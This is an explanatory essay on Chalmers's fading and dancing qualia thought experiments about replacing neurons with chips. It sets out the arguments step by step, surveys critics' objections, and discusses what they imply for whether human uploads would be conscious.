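# Fading and Dancing Qualia Arguments and the Conversion of Humans into Uploads

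## Functional duplicates, consciousness and the ways a human could become an upload

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments are two thought experiments about what would happen to a person's experience if artificial parts gradually took over the work of the neurons in their brain. David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), used them to argue that as long as the new parts did the same job as the old ones, the person would go on seeing red and feeling a headache exactly as before. If Chalmers is right, consciousness does not depend on what the brain is made of, and a computer that reproduced the workings of someone's brain closely enough would be conscious too.

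In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that humans who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to leave their biological brains behind, a move most writers call mind uploading. Becoming an upload would be a poor choice if uploads had no experience. So whether it makes sense to convert existing humans, and whether doing so is less risky than creating new kinds of digital mind, depends a good deal on how far the two arguments succeed.

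### Experience and organization

In the fading and dancing qualia arguments, "consciousness" has the meaning Chalmers gives it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he says that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to hear a clarinet or smell mothballs, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. From here on, "experience" refers to consciousness in this sense, as distinct from ordinary meanings such as being awake, paying attention or being able to report what one sees.

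Qualia (singular "quale") are the felt qualities that make one experience different from another. Alex Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, suggests imagining a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one. The three experiences differ in what they are like, and the crimson one is more like the vermilion one than the turquoise one. Some philosophers define qualia more narrowly. Daniel Dennett, who rejects them, takes them to be ineffable and private. Chalmers's two arguments require only that experiences differ in what they are like, as these three do.

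The other basic notion is functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers specifies it by giving the number of components, the possible states of each component, and the rules for how each component's next state and the system's output depend on the earlier states and the input.

*What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) describes a simple device that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states, S1 and S2. If it is in S1 and receives a 1, it outputs "Odd" and goes into S2. If it is in S2 and receives a 1, it outputs "Even" and goes back to S1. These two rules describe the device's whole organization. An engineer could build it from gears and pulleys, in which case S1 would be an arrangement of the gears, or from electronics, in which case S1 would be an electronic state. Two people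 could also carry out the process, each following one of the rules.

Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. An observer could label the water's state at the first shout "S1" and its state at the second "S2", and claim that the bucket can count. Block answers that a genuine realization must also satisfy conditionals about what the system would have done with a different input or from a different state. Unlike the gears, the bucket fails this test. Without some such requirement, almost anything would share a brain's organization, and it would be silly to suppose that organization determines experience.

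A brain has organization at many levels of detail. At a very coarse level it is two hemispheres affecting each other, which many quite different minds would have in common. Chalmers therefore requires a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough. A *functional duplicate* of a person (Chalmers's term is "functional isomorph") is a system with the same organization at that level, in the corresponding states at the same moment. Without the requirement about states, a sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of someone wide awake. A machine that gave all of a person's answers through a quite different internal process would not be a duplicate, because it would share the person's behaviour but not their organization. Chalmers's two arguments don't apply directly to such a machine.

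### Two ways a duplicate might differ

Chalmers concludes that any functional duplicate of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind, a principle he calls organizational invariance. The principle would fail if a duplicate had no experience at all, which philosophers call *absent qualia*. It would also fail if a duplicate had experience of a different kind, such as seeing blue where the original sees red, which they call *inverted qualia*.

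The best-known case for absent qualia comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block imagines that the government of China agrees to realize a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and a simple instruction of the form "if the system is in this state and that input arrives, send this output and change the state to that". Satellites display the current state to everyone, and the radios connect the population to an artificial body. Together, the citizens and the body have the functional organization of a particular person. Most people feel that there is nothing it is like to be that system, over and above what it is like to be each of the citizens. John Searle similarly thought that a system of water pipes, with each connection standing in for a synapse, could have the right formal structure and still understand and feel nothing.

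Block himself calls appeals to such intuitions "notoriously fallible". Chalmers replies that it is no more obvious how a hundred billion neurons could produce experience than how a billion people with radios could, yet the neurons do. Block anticipated this reply, arguing that people know from their own case that brains have qualia and can therefore overrule their doubts about brains, but nobody has such knowledge about the Chinese system. Its winces are no evidence of pain either, since its designers built it to wince as a human would. Block seems right about the asymmetry, but it shows only that there is no positive evidence of experience in the Chinese system, not that there is evidence against it.

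In Block's story, each citizen carries out one line of a table describing the person as a whole, whereas in Chalmers's retelling each citizen plays the part of a single neuron. Block suspects that the intuition draws some of its force from how little the inner workings of his system resemble human psychology or neurophysiology. To that extent, the intuition is weaker against Chalmers's version, which keeps the brain's entire causal structure.

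The idea of inverted qualia is older. In the seventeenth century, Locke wondered whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so neither would ever find out. Byrne explains that a simple swap would probably be detectable in ordinary human colour vision because the colours are not symmetrical. For instance, dark yellow looks brown, which is a different sort of colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that the worry remains. A creature that saw just two colours might have no such asymmetries, and a duplicate's experiences might in any case fall outside the human range. Red and blue are a convenient illustration of the general question of whether a difference in material could change what an experience is like when the organization stays the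 same.

### What the laws of nature allow

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers also defends the coherence of zombies, which are physically identical to normal people, down to the last particle, but have no experience. This seems to conflict with his view that a silicon copy of a person would be conscious, because it implies that even a perfect physical copy could lack consciousness.

The answer depends on whether "could" means logically or empirically possible. Something is *logically* possible if its description contains no contradiction. A mile-high unicycle is logically possible, and Chalmers thinks a zombie is too. Something is *empirically* possible (he also says "naturally" or "nomologically") if the laws of the actual world allow it. Zombies, he writes, are "probably empirically impossible". These two views are consistent. A world without relativity is also intelligible, but that isn't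 evidence against Einstein's theory.

If Chalmers is right that zombies are coherent, experience does not follow from the physical facts by logic alone. A law may still connect the two, and he proposes organizational invariance as that law. He calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that the right organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, even if experience is something more than organization. This is compatible with some forms of physicalism and with property dualism, the view that experiences have properties over and above the physical ones. Chalmers suspects that even the population of China, suitably organized, would be conscious as a whole.

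Empirical possibility is what matters for uploading, because an upload would have to run under the laws of our world. To challenge the principle, a critic must therefore give some reason to think that an unconscious silicon duplicate could exist under those laws, not merely describe one. Chalmers does not claim to have a proof of the principle. He offers the replacement arguments as a way to get past conflicting intuitions, by showing that people who accept absent or inverted qualia must also accept implausible claims elsewhere.

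### Functionalist and biological theories

The dispute about duplicates stems from a broader one about what in a brain gives rise to experience. Functionalists think it is causal structure, so a nonbiological system with the right organization can be conscious. Biological theorists think it is living tissue or some specific biological process. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are what matter, as the dominant framework of recent decades, and biological naturalism as an alternative that has been gaining support.

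Searle calls his view biological naturalism. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he holds that consciousness is a feature of the brain as digestion is a feature of the stomach, and that it arises from neurobiological processes down to the level of brain chemistry. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Chalmers objects to such views because nobody has found a difference of principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons produce experience. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports that Block now frames the issue as one between "meat" and computational role, and that he argues introspection alone cannot settle it.

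A biological theorist might claim that a silicon system could have exactly the organization of a human brain and still feel nothing. This contradicts organizational invariance, and it is the claim the replacement arguments are meant to undermine. A biological theorist might instead claim that silicon chips could not have that organization in the first place. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that leans toward this second claim. They argue that processes at every scale in a living brain, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. They do not restrict consciousness to carbon, and accept that some other material could in principle do the same thing. Someone persuaded by this could accept Chalmers's principle and still doubt that any chip will ever satisfy its conditions. Chalmers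 grants that if silicon cannot duplicate what neurons do, his principle has no bearing on silicon. The distinction would offer little comfort to a person about to become an upload, because on either claim the upload might not be conscious.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that one can accept computational functionalism and still deny that systems running on standard digital processors are conscious. So even if a person with artificial neurons in their skull would be conscious, a case for uploading must still show that a program running in a data centre would be too.

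### From a brain to a computer

An *upload*, or emulation, is a computer system that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain. Chalmers describes three ways of making one.

In *gradual uploading*, a tiny device attaches to one neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and its connections to neighbouring neurons. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, perhaps communicating by radio with a computer outside the body that does the processing. The procedure is then repeated on other neurons. It might take hours or years, and the brain keeps working throughout. Partway through, the person is a *partial upload*, with both biological and artificial neurons. By the end, nothing biological is left in the brain.

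In *destructive uploading*, technicians would freeze the brain and analyse it in thin layers, recording the neurons in each layer and their connections. They would then load the record into a computer model that simulates neural activity. The original would not survive the slicing. *Nondestructive uploading* would get the same information without damaging the brain, most likely through some form of imaging far more precise than any that existed when Chalmers wrote about it in 2010. Both are forms of *scan-and-copy uploading*.

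*Conversion* means turning an existing human into an upload so that the biological body is no longer in use. Nondestructive uploading does not by itself convert anyone, because it creates an upload but leaves the human in much the same condition as before. To complete the conversion, someone would have to kill the human.

The replacement arguments apply most directly to gradual uploading, because they more or less consist of describing it and asking what the person feels at each stage. They apply to scan-and-copy uploading only through organizational invariance. If organization determines experience, it should not matter whether the organization was transferred to the computer neuron by neuron or all at once. In both cases Chalmers assumes a *perfect* upload, in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of each neuron and of anything else in the brain that turns out to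 matter.

A *novel digital mind* is a digital system that may be conscious but is not an emulation of any human brain. One example would be a conscious AI system that engineers had designed from scratch. According to organizational invariance, if a system has experiences, its functional duplicates have the same experiences. An upload has a human original whose consciousness nobody seriously doubts, but a novel digital mind has no original, so the principle does not establish whether it is conscious.

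Even if an upload is conscious, it may not be the same person as the human who was uploaded. Chalmers treats consciousness and identity as separate questions, and he illustrates the difference with a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin is a functional duplicate and has the same kinds of experience, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Functional organization may therefore guarantee that an upload is conscious without guaranteeing that it is the original person. Chalmers is inclined to accept functionalist theories and thinks uploads would almost certainly be conscious if those theories are correct, but he says he would still hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

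## The fading qualia argument, step by step

### Replacement stories before Chalmers

Stories about swapping neurons for chips go back at least to 1980, the year Searle published his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and his answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He thought the brain has causal powers that a program doesn't supply.

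The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in the same issue of the journal. He imagined integrated circuits gradually replacing your brain cells, each with the same input and output as the cell it replaced. You would probably go on talking just as you do now. But if Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words, which would just be noises that the circuits made you produce. Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing and took it to count against Searle. Searle answered that he had never claimed to prove that chips couldn't have a mind. He thought experiments would have to determine whether silicon could do the electrochemical work of a damaged brain.

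In another reply, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them firing, and a demon who stimulates them as if they had fired. Steven Savitt discussed the demon again in 1982, and Tom Cuda published *Against Neural Chauvinism* in 1985. Chalmers cites Pylyshyn, Savitt and Cuda, along with Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), and acknowledges that the replacement scenario is familiar.

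Chalmers adapted Pylyshyn's story, which was about meaning, to ask about experience. He also focused on the stages between the first chip and the last, which Pylyshyn had passed over quickly. He asks what it is like to be someone whose brain is half silicon, and argues that anyone who believes in absent qualia will have trouble giving a credible answer. He set out this argument in the 1995 paper and again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Mogensen (2025) criticizes it in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, but still calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of.

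### From one neuron to Robot

Chalmers begins with the assumption he wants to refute, that a functional duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience. He imagines a duplicate of himself with silicon chips in place of neurons and calls it Robot. Silicon is only an example, and a reader who doubts that some other material could support experience can substitute that material.

Between the person and Robot there is a series of intermediate systems. To make the first, engineers replace a single neuron with a chip. The chip's neighbours are still living neurons, so it needs transducers, tiny devices that convert the incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes a response, and other devices, called effectors, convert it back into electrical and chemical outputs. The neighbouring neurons receive exactly what the old neuron would have sent.

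Next, the engineers replace a neuron beside the first one. The two chips no longer need to communicate through chemistry, so the engineers replace the transducers and effectors between them with an ordinary digital connection. They repeat this with larger and larger groups of neighbouring neurons. No biochemistry remains inside a group, and only its edge still has transducers and effectors. By the end, every neuron is a chip, and the remaining transducers and effectors link the chips to the body's senses and muscles. If glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) turn out to matter to how the brain works, the engineers replace those too.

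A chip has to respond to every input as the neuron it replaces would have, but it doesn't have to copy the chemistry inside the neuron. If every chip meets this requirement, every system in the series is a functional duplicate of the original person. Chalmers assumes that such chips are possible, at least in principle.

### The argument in numbered steps

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional duplicate of a conscious person, has no experience.
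2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each differs from the one before by a tiny replacement, and all of them are functional duplicates of the person.
3. The person has vivid experience and Robot has none. So somewhere in the series, either experience goes from vivid to nothing in a single step, or it passes through faded stages.
4. Experience does not go from vivid to nothing in a single tiny step.
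5. At a faded stage, the person would still make all their old judgments about what they were experiencing, because their organization had not changed. Most of those judgments would be false.
6. A conscious, rational person whose mind is working normally is not wrong about their own experience on that scale.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experience.

The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chalmers denies that he relies on the same reasoning. He doesn't assume that one more chip makes no difference, and he allows that experience might come in degrees. He objects to what the intermediate degrees would have to be like.

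Nothing in the seven steps depends on silicon. Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one at a time, or people of ordinary size with radio links to the body, so that the series ends at something very close to Block's population of China. He then lets the workers double up on their jobs and keep written records of each component's state, until one worker does everything, which is nearly the Chinese room. Chalmers thinks that if the causal organization survives these changes, even among marks on paper, the system has experience, though he doesn't expect the worker to share it. These cases show how much the argument would establish if it worked, and many readers will see them as a reason to re-examine the premises.

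### Against sudden disappearance

On one branch of the argument, experience is vivid up to some point in the series and completely gone one chip later. Chalmers calls this *suddenly disappearing qualia*.

Chalmers objects to the idea that experience would vanish suddenly at some threshold. The threshold would be arbitrary, since there is no reason for it to fall when 50 percent of the neurons are left, or 25 percent, or any other figure. If the engineers replaced the critical neuron bit by bit, the replacement of a few molecules would end everything the person was seeing, hearing and feeling. A sudden disappearance would also require what Chalmers calls "brute discontinuities" in the laws of nature, unlike any found elsewhere.

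One might object that small causes often have large effects. Chalmers replies that the effect in such systems still depends continuously on the cause, so even if a tiny push produces an enormous change, some smaller push would have produced a moderate one. If experience depended on neurons in that way, some intermediate systems would have intermediate experience. That is the fading case, which he addresses separately.

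The 1995 paper adds that if replacing a single neuron with a chip could make experience vanish, someone could switch back and forth between the two and make a whole field of experience blink in and out. Mogensen doubts that this adds much. Some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, people never notice the gaps because they aren't conscious during them, so flickering may be less bizarre than it sounds. The arbitrariness of the threshold and the break in natural law seem to be better reasons for doubting sudden disappearance, though neither shows that it is impossible. Chalmers says only that its plausibility is very low.

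### Joe at the basketball game

That leaves *fading qualia*. Chalmers imagines that the original person is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, among shouting fans and the smell of junk food, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He gives the name Joe to a system near the middle of the series, whose experience has faded a good deal but hasn't gone.

Joe sees a tepid pink where the original person sees bright red. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a very mild twinge. Many shades of red that look different to the original person look the same to him. Chalmers uses these details as illustrations and accepts that experience might fade in ways nobody can picture. But it must at some point stop being bright and lose its finer distinctions. If all of these lasted until the final moment and then went together, that would be sudden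 disappearance again.

Joe tells his friends about the vivid red and yellow uniforms. If they ask, he says he can see many subtly different reds. He may complain about the noise. He isn't lying, because the same processes lead him and the original person to say these things. If judging is a matter of how a system functions, Joe also judges that he is seeing bright red. He is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and he can't correct his mistake by paying closer attention.

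Joe's case is harder to accept than Robot's. Robot also says that it sees bright red, but if it has no experience then, as Chalmers puts it, there is in a sense nobody in there to be wrong. Anyone who believes in absent qualia already accepts that. Joe, however, is conscious. He can hold a sensible conversation, his beliefs are coherent, and he has none of the confusion of blind patients who deny their blindness. Chalmers claims that in every familiar case, conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can generally judge their experience accurately, so Joe would be a striking exception.

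Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, and it presumably gets thinner as one goes back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites. But in these cases functioning changes too. A drowsy person doesn't believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog sees fewer colours than a human does and is worse at telling colours apart. Joe can still distinguish wavelengths as finely as ever, and he would have to do it while the differences were missing from his experience. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience is probably just as rich as the original person's, and that Robot's is too.

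The evidence for the claim about accurate judgment comes entirely from people with biological brains. Chalmers extends the claim to Joe, whose brain is half silicon, which is exactly the kind of case he and the biological theorist disagree about. Chalmers's reason for extending it is that Joe's cognitive processes work as well as anyone's. How strong that reason is depends on whether "working well" is purely a matter of organization.

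### Searle's trapped patient

Searle described the middle of the process differently. In a passage that Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the patient finds that their conscious experience is shrinking as the chips go in. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind." Instead they hear their own voice, no longer under their control, reporting a red object. Their experience eventually disappears, though they seem perfectly well to everyone else.

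If this could happen, a person's experience could fade without the person being deceived about it. Searle's patient knows that it is fading but can't say so. This would avoid step 5, in which the faded person keeps their old judgments.

Chalmers replies that there is no room in the patient for the new beliefs. The patient is supposed to be amazed, to believe that they are going blind and to want to cry out. Unless one accepts a very strong form of dualism, these states must correspond to something happening in the system. Each surviving neuron behaves as it would have without the operation, when it helped to support the usual beliefs, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips support the new ones. Neurons and silicon might produce the amazement together, but this effect would never show up anywhere in the processing, and Chalmers calls that magical.

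He also points to the size of the change. Swapping neurons for silicon might conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue. It is much harder to believe that it could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" while leaving the brain's organization as it was.

This looks like a good answer to the story of the trapped patient, but it is less decisive against a view that would fit well with what Searle said in 1980. If meaning depends on the material of the brain, the chips might remove beliefs without adding new ones. Joe would then say "bright red" as Pylyshyn's speaker did, without meaning anything by it. He wouldn't be mistaken about his experience, because he would no longer have beliefs about most of it. Chalmers leaves room for this view when he says that Joe misjudges his experience "on a functional construal of judgment". But the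 view doesn't help the critic much, because there would still be a mismatch, of a different kind, between Joe's experience and his thinking. He would have a pale pink experience and be unable to form the thought that it was pale, even though he reasoned and talked as fluently as ever.

Searle also raised the possibility that the chips would slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets this aside because a paralysed patient would no longer have the original organization, so his principle would not apply.

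### Nanotransfer

In 2010 Chalmers used the same reasoning to ask whether an upload would be conscious, in the essay later excerpted as *Mind Uploading*. Devices that copy neurons now do the engineers' job, in a method of gradual uploading he calls *nanotransfer*. He assumes that the copies are perfect and that the person can't see or hear the work, so the person need not notice that anything is happening.

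Chalmers sees three possibilities for the person's consciousness: it might vanish at a single replacement, fade over several, or stay throughout. Real uploading might replace whole brain areas at a time rather than single neurons, which complicates the argument. If consciousness vanished when a large area was replaced, that would seem less arbitrary than if it vanished when one neuron was replaced.

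Chalmers responds by splitting up the component that seems to make the difference. Suppose experience disappears when a computer takes over some large region. We can instead replace that region in ten parts, one after another. Either experience now fades across the ten replacements or it vanishes at one of them. If it vanishes at one, we can split that part into ten and repeat. A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so about eleven rounds would take us from the whole brain to a single cell, and we could then continue inside the cell. Eventually, either experience fades or it vanishes when something tiny is replaced. Someone who believes in sudden disappearance therefore can't avoid this choice by replacing the brain in bigger pieces. The splitting does not itself show that a single cell couldn't be decisive. Chalmers rejects that possibility because of how unlikely it seems.

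His description of fading is also slightly different in the uploading essay, where experience gets less complex rather than paler and quieter, as it does in the basketball story. A partial upload might have lost visual experience and kept auditory experience, or their colour experience might have shrunk from the normal three-dimensional range to black and white. In either case, they would go on describing the sunset as before.

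Chalmers then imagines a society in which partial uploads are common. If experience can fade, some of these people have badly degraded consciousness but insist that nothing has changed. If it can vanish suddenly, some of them would lose it altogether after one more small replacement. He thinks people would find both ideas hard to take seriously about their own friends and relatives, and would come to regard them much as they would regard the suggestion that some ethnic group consists of zombies. He then extends the reasoning to more and more complete uploads, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious as well.

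He is probably right about what people would come to believe, but their belief would not be much evidence. Perfect replacements guarantee that a partial upload behaves normally whether their experience is intact, faded or gone, so neither their behaviour nor their sincere reports can show which is true. Someone who planned to have a tenth of their brain replaced, and to stop if anything felt wrong, would have no protection against fading qualia, because they would be sure that they felt fine even if their qualia were fading.

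### Which premises an opponent can deny

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, in a field where nobody can disprove even the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He compares the replacement stories to Schrödinger's cat, an imaginary animal that a literal reading of quantum mechanics seems to leave both alive and dead. The cat doesn't settle which interpretation of the theory is correct, but every interpretation must account for it, and some do so better than others.

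Dennett likes the fading and dancing arguments, and he has wondered why they don't lead Chalmers to give up the idea that there is a gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing about experience. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replies that the arguments only put biological and nonbiological systems on a par, so the gap is as wide for both. He adds that our reasons for thinking a nonbiological system is conscious are inconclusive in the same way as our reasons for thinking other people are. A biological theorist could fairly object that the case for other people is stronger, because they share our biology as well as our organization.

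In his 1995 paper, Chalmers sees only two ways for an opponent to resist the argument. The opponent can accept that a rational, conscious being might be hugely mistaken about its own experience, or that experience might disappear suddenly, which would involve a break in natural law. Critics have also challenged the argument at other points.

Some deny that the series of duplicates could exist, because they doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen grants the series for the sake of argument but denies that experience must either fade or suddenly vanish. He suggests that partway along the series there may be no fact of the matter about whether the person is having their original vivid experience, and that they are definitely not having a paler one. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defended sudden disappearance in 2024, and Mogensen also thinks a version of it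 is defensible. Anyone who holds that beliefs depend on living tissue can deny that Joe keeps his old judgments. Block rejects the premise that a person like Joe couldn't be so badly wrong. He also disputes Chalmers's claim that nothing is the matter with Joe, since the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are failing completely.

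## The dancing qualia argument and whether an upload would feel the same things

Even if the fading argument shows that a person whose neurons have all been replaced by chips still has experiences, those experiences might be of a different kind. The person might see blue where they used to see red, or some colour no human has ever seen. Block tentatively holds that experiences are biological states of the brain, as Pautz and Stoljar explain in their *Introduction* to a 2019 collection of essays on his work. If he is right, two people could behave in exactly the same way but have different colour experiences, because they respond to red objects with different brain states.

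Chalmers grants that the fading argument can't exclude such a case. Suppose red turns to purple and then to blue as the chips go in. Halfway along, the person calls the basketball uniforms bright red but sees bright purple. The person is still right that the colour is bright, and the shades they call different do differ in their experience. Joe was wrong about how much he was experiencing, but this person has only attached the word "red" to an unusual experience. Anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts that people can do that without making a mistake.

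Chalmers therefore needed a different argument, about a change that happens to one person while they are looking.

### Ten steps from red to blue

Suppose a person sees red when looking at an apple and their silicon duplicate sees blue. If engineers replaced the person's brain with silicon 10 percent at a time, they would get from the person to the duplicate in ten steps. Chalmers claims that at least one of these steps must change the color experience enough to notice.

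We can measure the distance between two colours in just noticeable differences, the smallest differences a person can detect. If red and blue are D of these apart, at least one of the ten steps must cover D/10 or more, because ten smaller steps would not add up to D. Red and blue are far more than ten just noticeable differences apart, so at least one step makes a difference that a person could notice if they had both experiences. This is true whether the colour changes evenly or all at once, and whichever part of the brain the engineers start with.

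There must then be two neighbouring stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but differ noticeably in experience. To keep the story simple, Chalmers lets himself be one of them and calls the other Bill. They are alike except that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one. Chalmers sees a red apple, and Bill sees a blue one. (Bill's colour might be closer to red than that, but the argument needs only a noticeable difference.)

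### The switch

Engineers build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so their states stay synchronized, but a switch allows only one at a time to send signals back.

Before anyone flips the switch, Chalmers sees red, since the backup has no effect. When someone flips it, the silicon circuit takes over. Chalmers is now physically the same as Bill, apart from a disconnected piece of neural tissue that does nothing. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers must see blue too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, Chalmers's experience of the apple on his desk alternates between red and blue.

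He notices nothing, because the silicon circuit sends out exactly the signals that the neural one would have sent, and the rest of his brain carries on as it would have. He isn't startled, doesn't lose his train of thought, and forms no belief that the apple has changed. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that a rational person paying full attention to an apple could miss such a change. He concludes that the experience wouldn't change, and that the duplicate at the end of the series sees red too.

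The same set-up can be used to argue against absent qualia. If experience faded along the series, two neighbouring stages would differ noticeably in vividness, and a switch could change the person's experience from vivid to tepid and back. Mogensen points out that this person, unlike someone whose experience goes on and off, is conscious throughout.

*What Panpsychists Should Reject*, a philosophy paper that retells the switch story, explains why the switch is a poor comparison to change blindness, people's frequent failure to notice large changes in a scene. People can see those changes if they are told which feature to watch, but no amount of attention would help them notice the change the switch makes.

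Aides suggests in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that the person might notice the flips, because brains may be partly random and the two circuits' states would then diverge. He compares the result to a film that alternates frames from two slightly different videos. Each video looks normal on its own, but a viewer may well see that something is wrong with the mixture. Engineers could deal with this by matching the circuits' states just before each flip. In any case, the person would be detecting mismatched signals, which they would do even if both circuits produced an experience of red.

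Chalmers says that someone could in principle do the experiment on him, but that it would be pointless because he would certainly report a constant red. He thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute, but that seems doubtful, since he would give the same report whatever he was experiencing.

*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) raises a related objection. Real planets and a computer simulation of them can share a causal structure, but only the planets move. Switching between neurons and silicon might be like switching between the planets and the simulation, except that only the person could see the difference. On this view, Chalmers has simply assumed that feeling, unlike movement, depends only on causal structure. The comparison shows that two systems can share a causal structure without sharing every property. But it is unclear how the person could "see" the difference when nothing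 in their thinking changes. If they can't, the objection implies that their qualia could dance without their noticing, which Chalmers finds incredible.

### Whether everyone's qualia might be dancing

Chalmers adds that the molecules in ordinary brains are constantly moving and being replaced. Natural selection would have kept neurons working despite this, but there was no selection pressure to keep their other properties constant. If experience depends on those properties, everyone's experiences of colour might be changing from moment to moment without anyone noticing. We dismiss this possibility because we believe that people can notice large changes in their own experience. An opponent who gives up that belief to defend inverted qualia can no longer dismiss the possibility for that reason.

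This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experience depends on the exact physical details of a neuron. It is less serious for Block, who suggests, according to Pautz and Stoljar, that experience may depend on the brain's electrochemical character. Replacing a neuron with a chip changes that character, but swapping one sodium ion for another doesn't. Chalmers says function is the only principled place to draw a line, but Block's line doesn't look arbitrary. Block would still have to explain why electrochemistry matters to what seeing red is like.

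### A change of experience or an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima give the most developed reply to the switch story in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998). They imagine Bob, who has two visual cortices, one carbon and one silicon, with a switch between them. With the carbon cortex connected, the whole system is CarboBob, who sees a red apple. With the silicon cortex connected, it is SiliBob, who sees a blue one. Flipping the switch changes experience in the sense that SiliBob's experience differs from CarboBob's, but it doesn't follow that anyone experiences a change. They argue that Chalmers moves from the first claim to the second by writing as if a single "I" or "you" had both experiences. They agree with him that it would be very implausible for one person's colours to dance unnoticed, but deny that he has shown this would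 happen.

If CarboBob and SiliBob are two different people taking turns with one body, then nobody fails to notice a change in their own experience. Chalmers kept the circuit to a tenth of the brain to make this reading implausible. He accepts that swapping half a brain might create a new person, who could hardly be expected to notice that someone else had been seeing red. It is much harder to believe that a patient who received an artificial patch of visual cortex would cease to exist, and the patch could be smaller than a tenth of the brain. Van Heuveln and colleagues don't want to rest their case on how many people there are, because they think any way of counting would beg the question.

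They also argue that SiliBob could not notice a change, and their best reason concerns memory. To notice that the apple has changed colour, Bob has to compare how it looks with how it looked a moment ago. He remembers a colour by reactivating some of the machinery he used to see it, not by consulting a store of past experiences. If that machinery is in the visual cortex, the switch affects the memory as well as the perception. SiliBob sees a blue apple and remembers a blue apple, so as far as he can tell it has always been blue.

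Chalmers also accepts that the person wouldn't notice the switch, but he finds this absurd. The memory argument makes it look less absurd. Chalmers relies on the principle that people can notice large changes in their own experience. In ordinary life, they notice such changes by comparing their present experience with a memory that hasn't changed. The switch changes both together, so ordinary life gives little reason to expect the principle to apply.

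However, one version of the case doesn't involve memory. Each side of the visual cortex deals with the opposite half of what a person sees. Suppose the engineers permanently replace only the circuits for the left half. If inverted qualia are possible, someone looking straight at a red apple might now see its left half as blue and its right half as red, and sincerely judge that it is the same colour all over. They would be wrong about how an apple in front of them looks, without comparing it to any past experience. Because they see both halves at once, the mistake can't be explained by saying that two people are taking turns. So the objection from memory weakens the version with the switch but doesn't remove the underlying difficulty.

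A critic could accept even the two-coloured apple. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, offers a deliberately crude model in which a module near the front of the brain does the introspecting, using signals from the visual cortex at the back. Replacing the back might change the experience completely while the signals to the front stayed the same. The module would then detect no change, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing absurd in that. Whether a rational person could plausibly be like this depends on how reliable introspection is in general, and so does the fading argument.

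Van Heuveln and colleagues also consider a switch that, with each flip, destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain might as well have come from nowhere, so it doesn't notice a change. They think the same must be true when only the visual cortex is swapped. This inference seems too quick, because a whole-brain swap is far above the limit that Chalmers set. But a whole-brain swap does closely resemble scan-and-copy uploading, so someone who uploads that way can't appeal directly to Chalmers's switch scenario.

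### Which argument is stronger

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, even against absent qualia. He wrote that an opponent might accept fading qualia, but that dancing qualia are "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the change is so sudden and striking. Mogensen reports that Chalmers reversed this ranking in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010).

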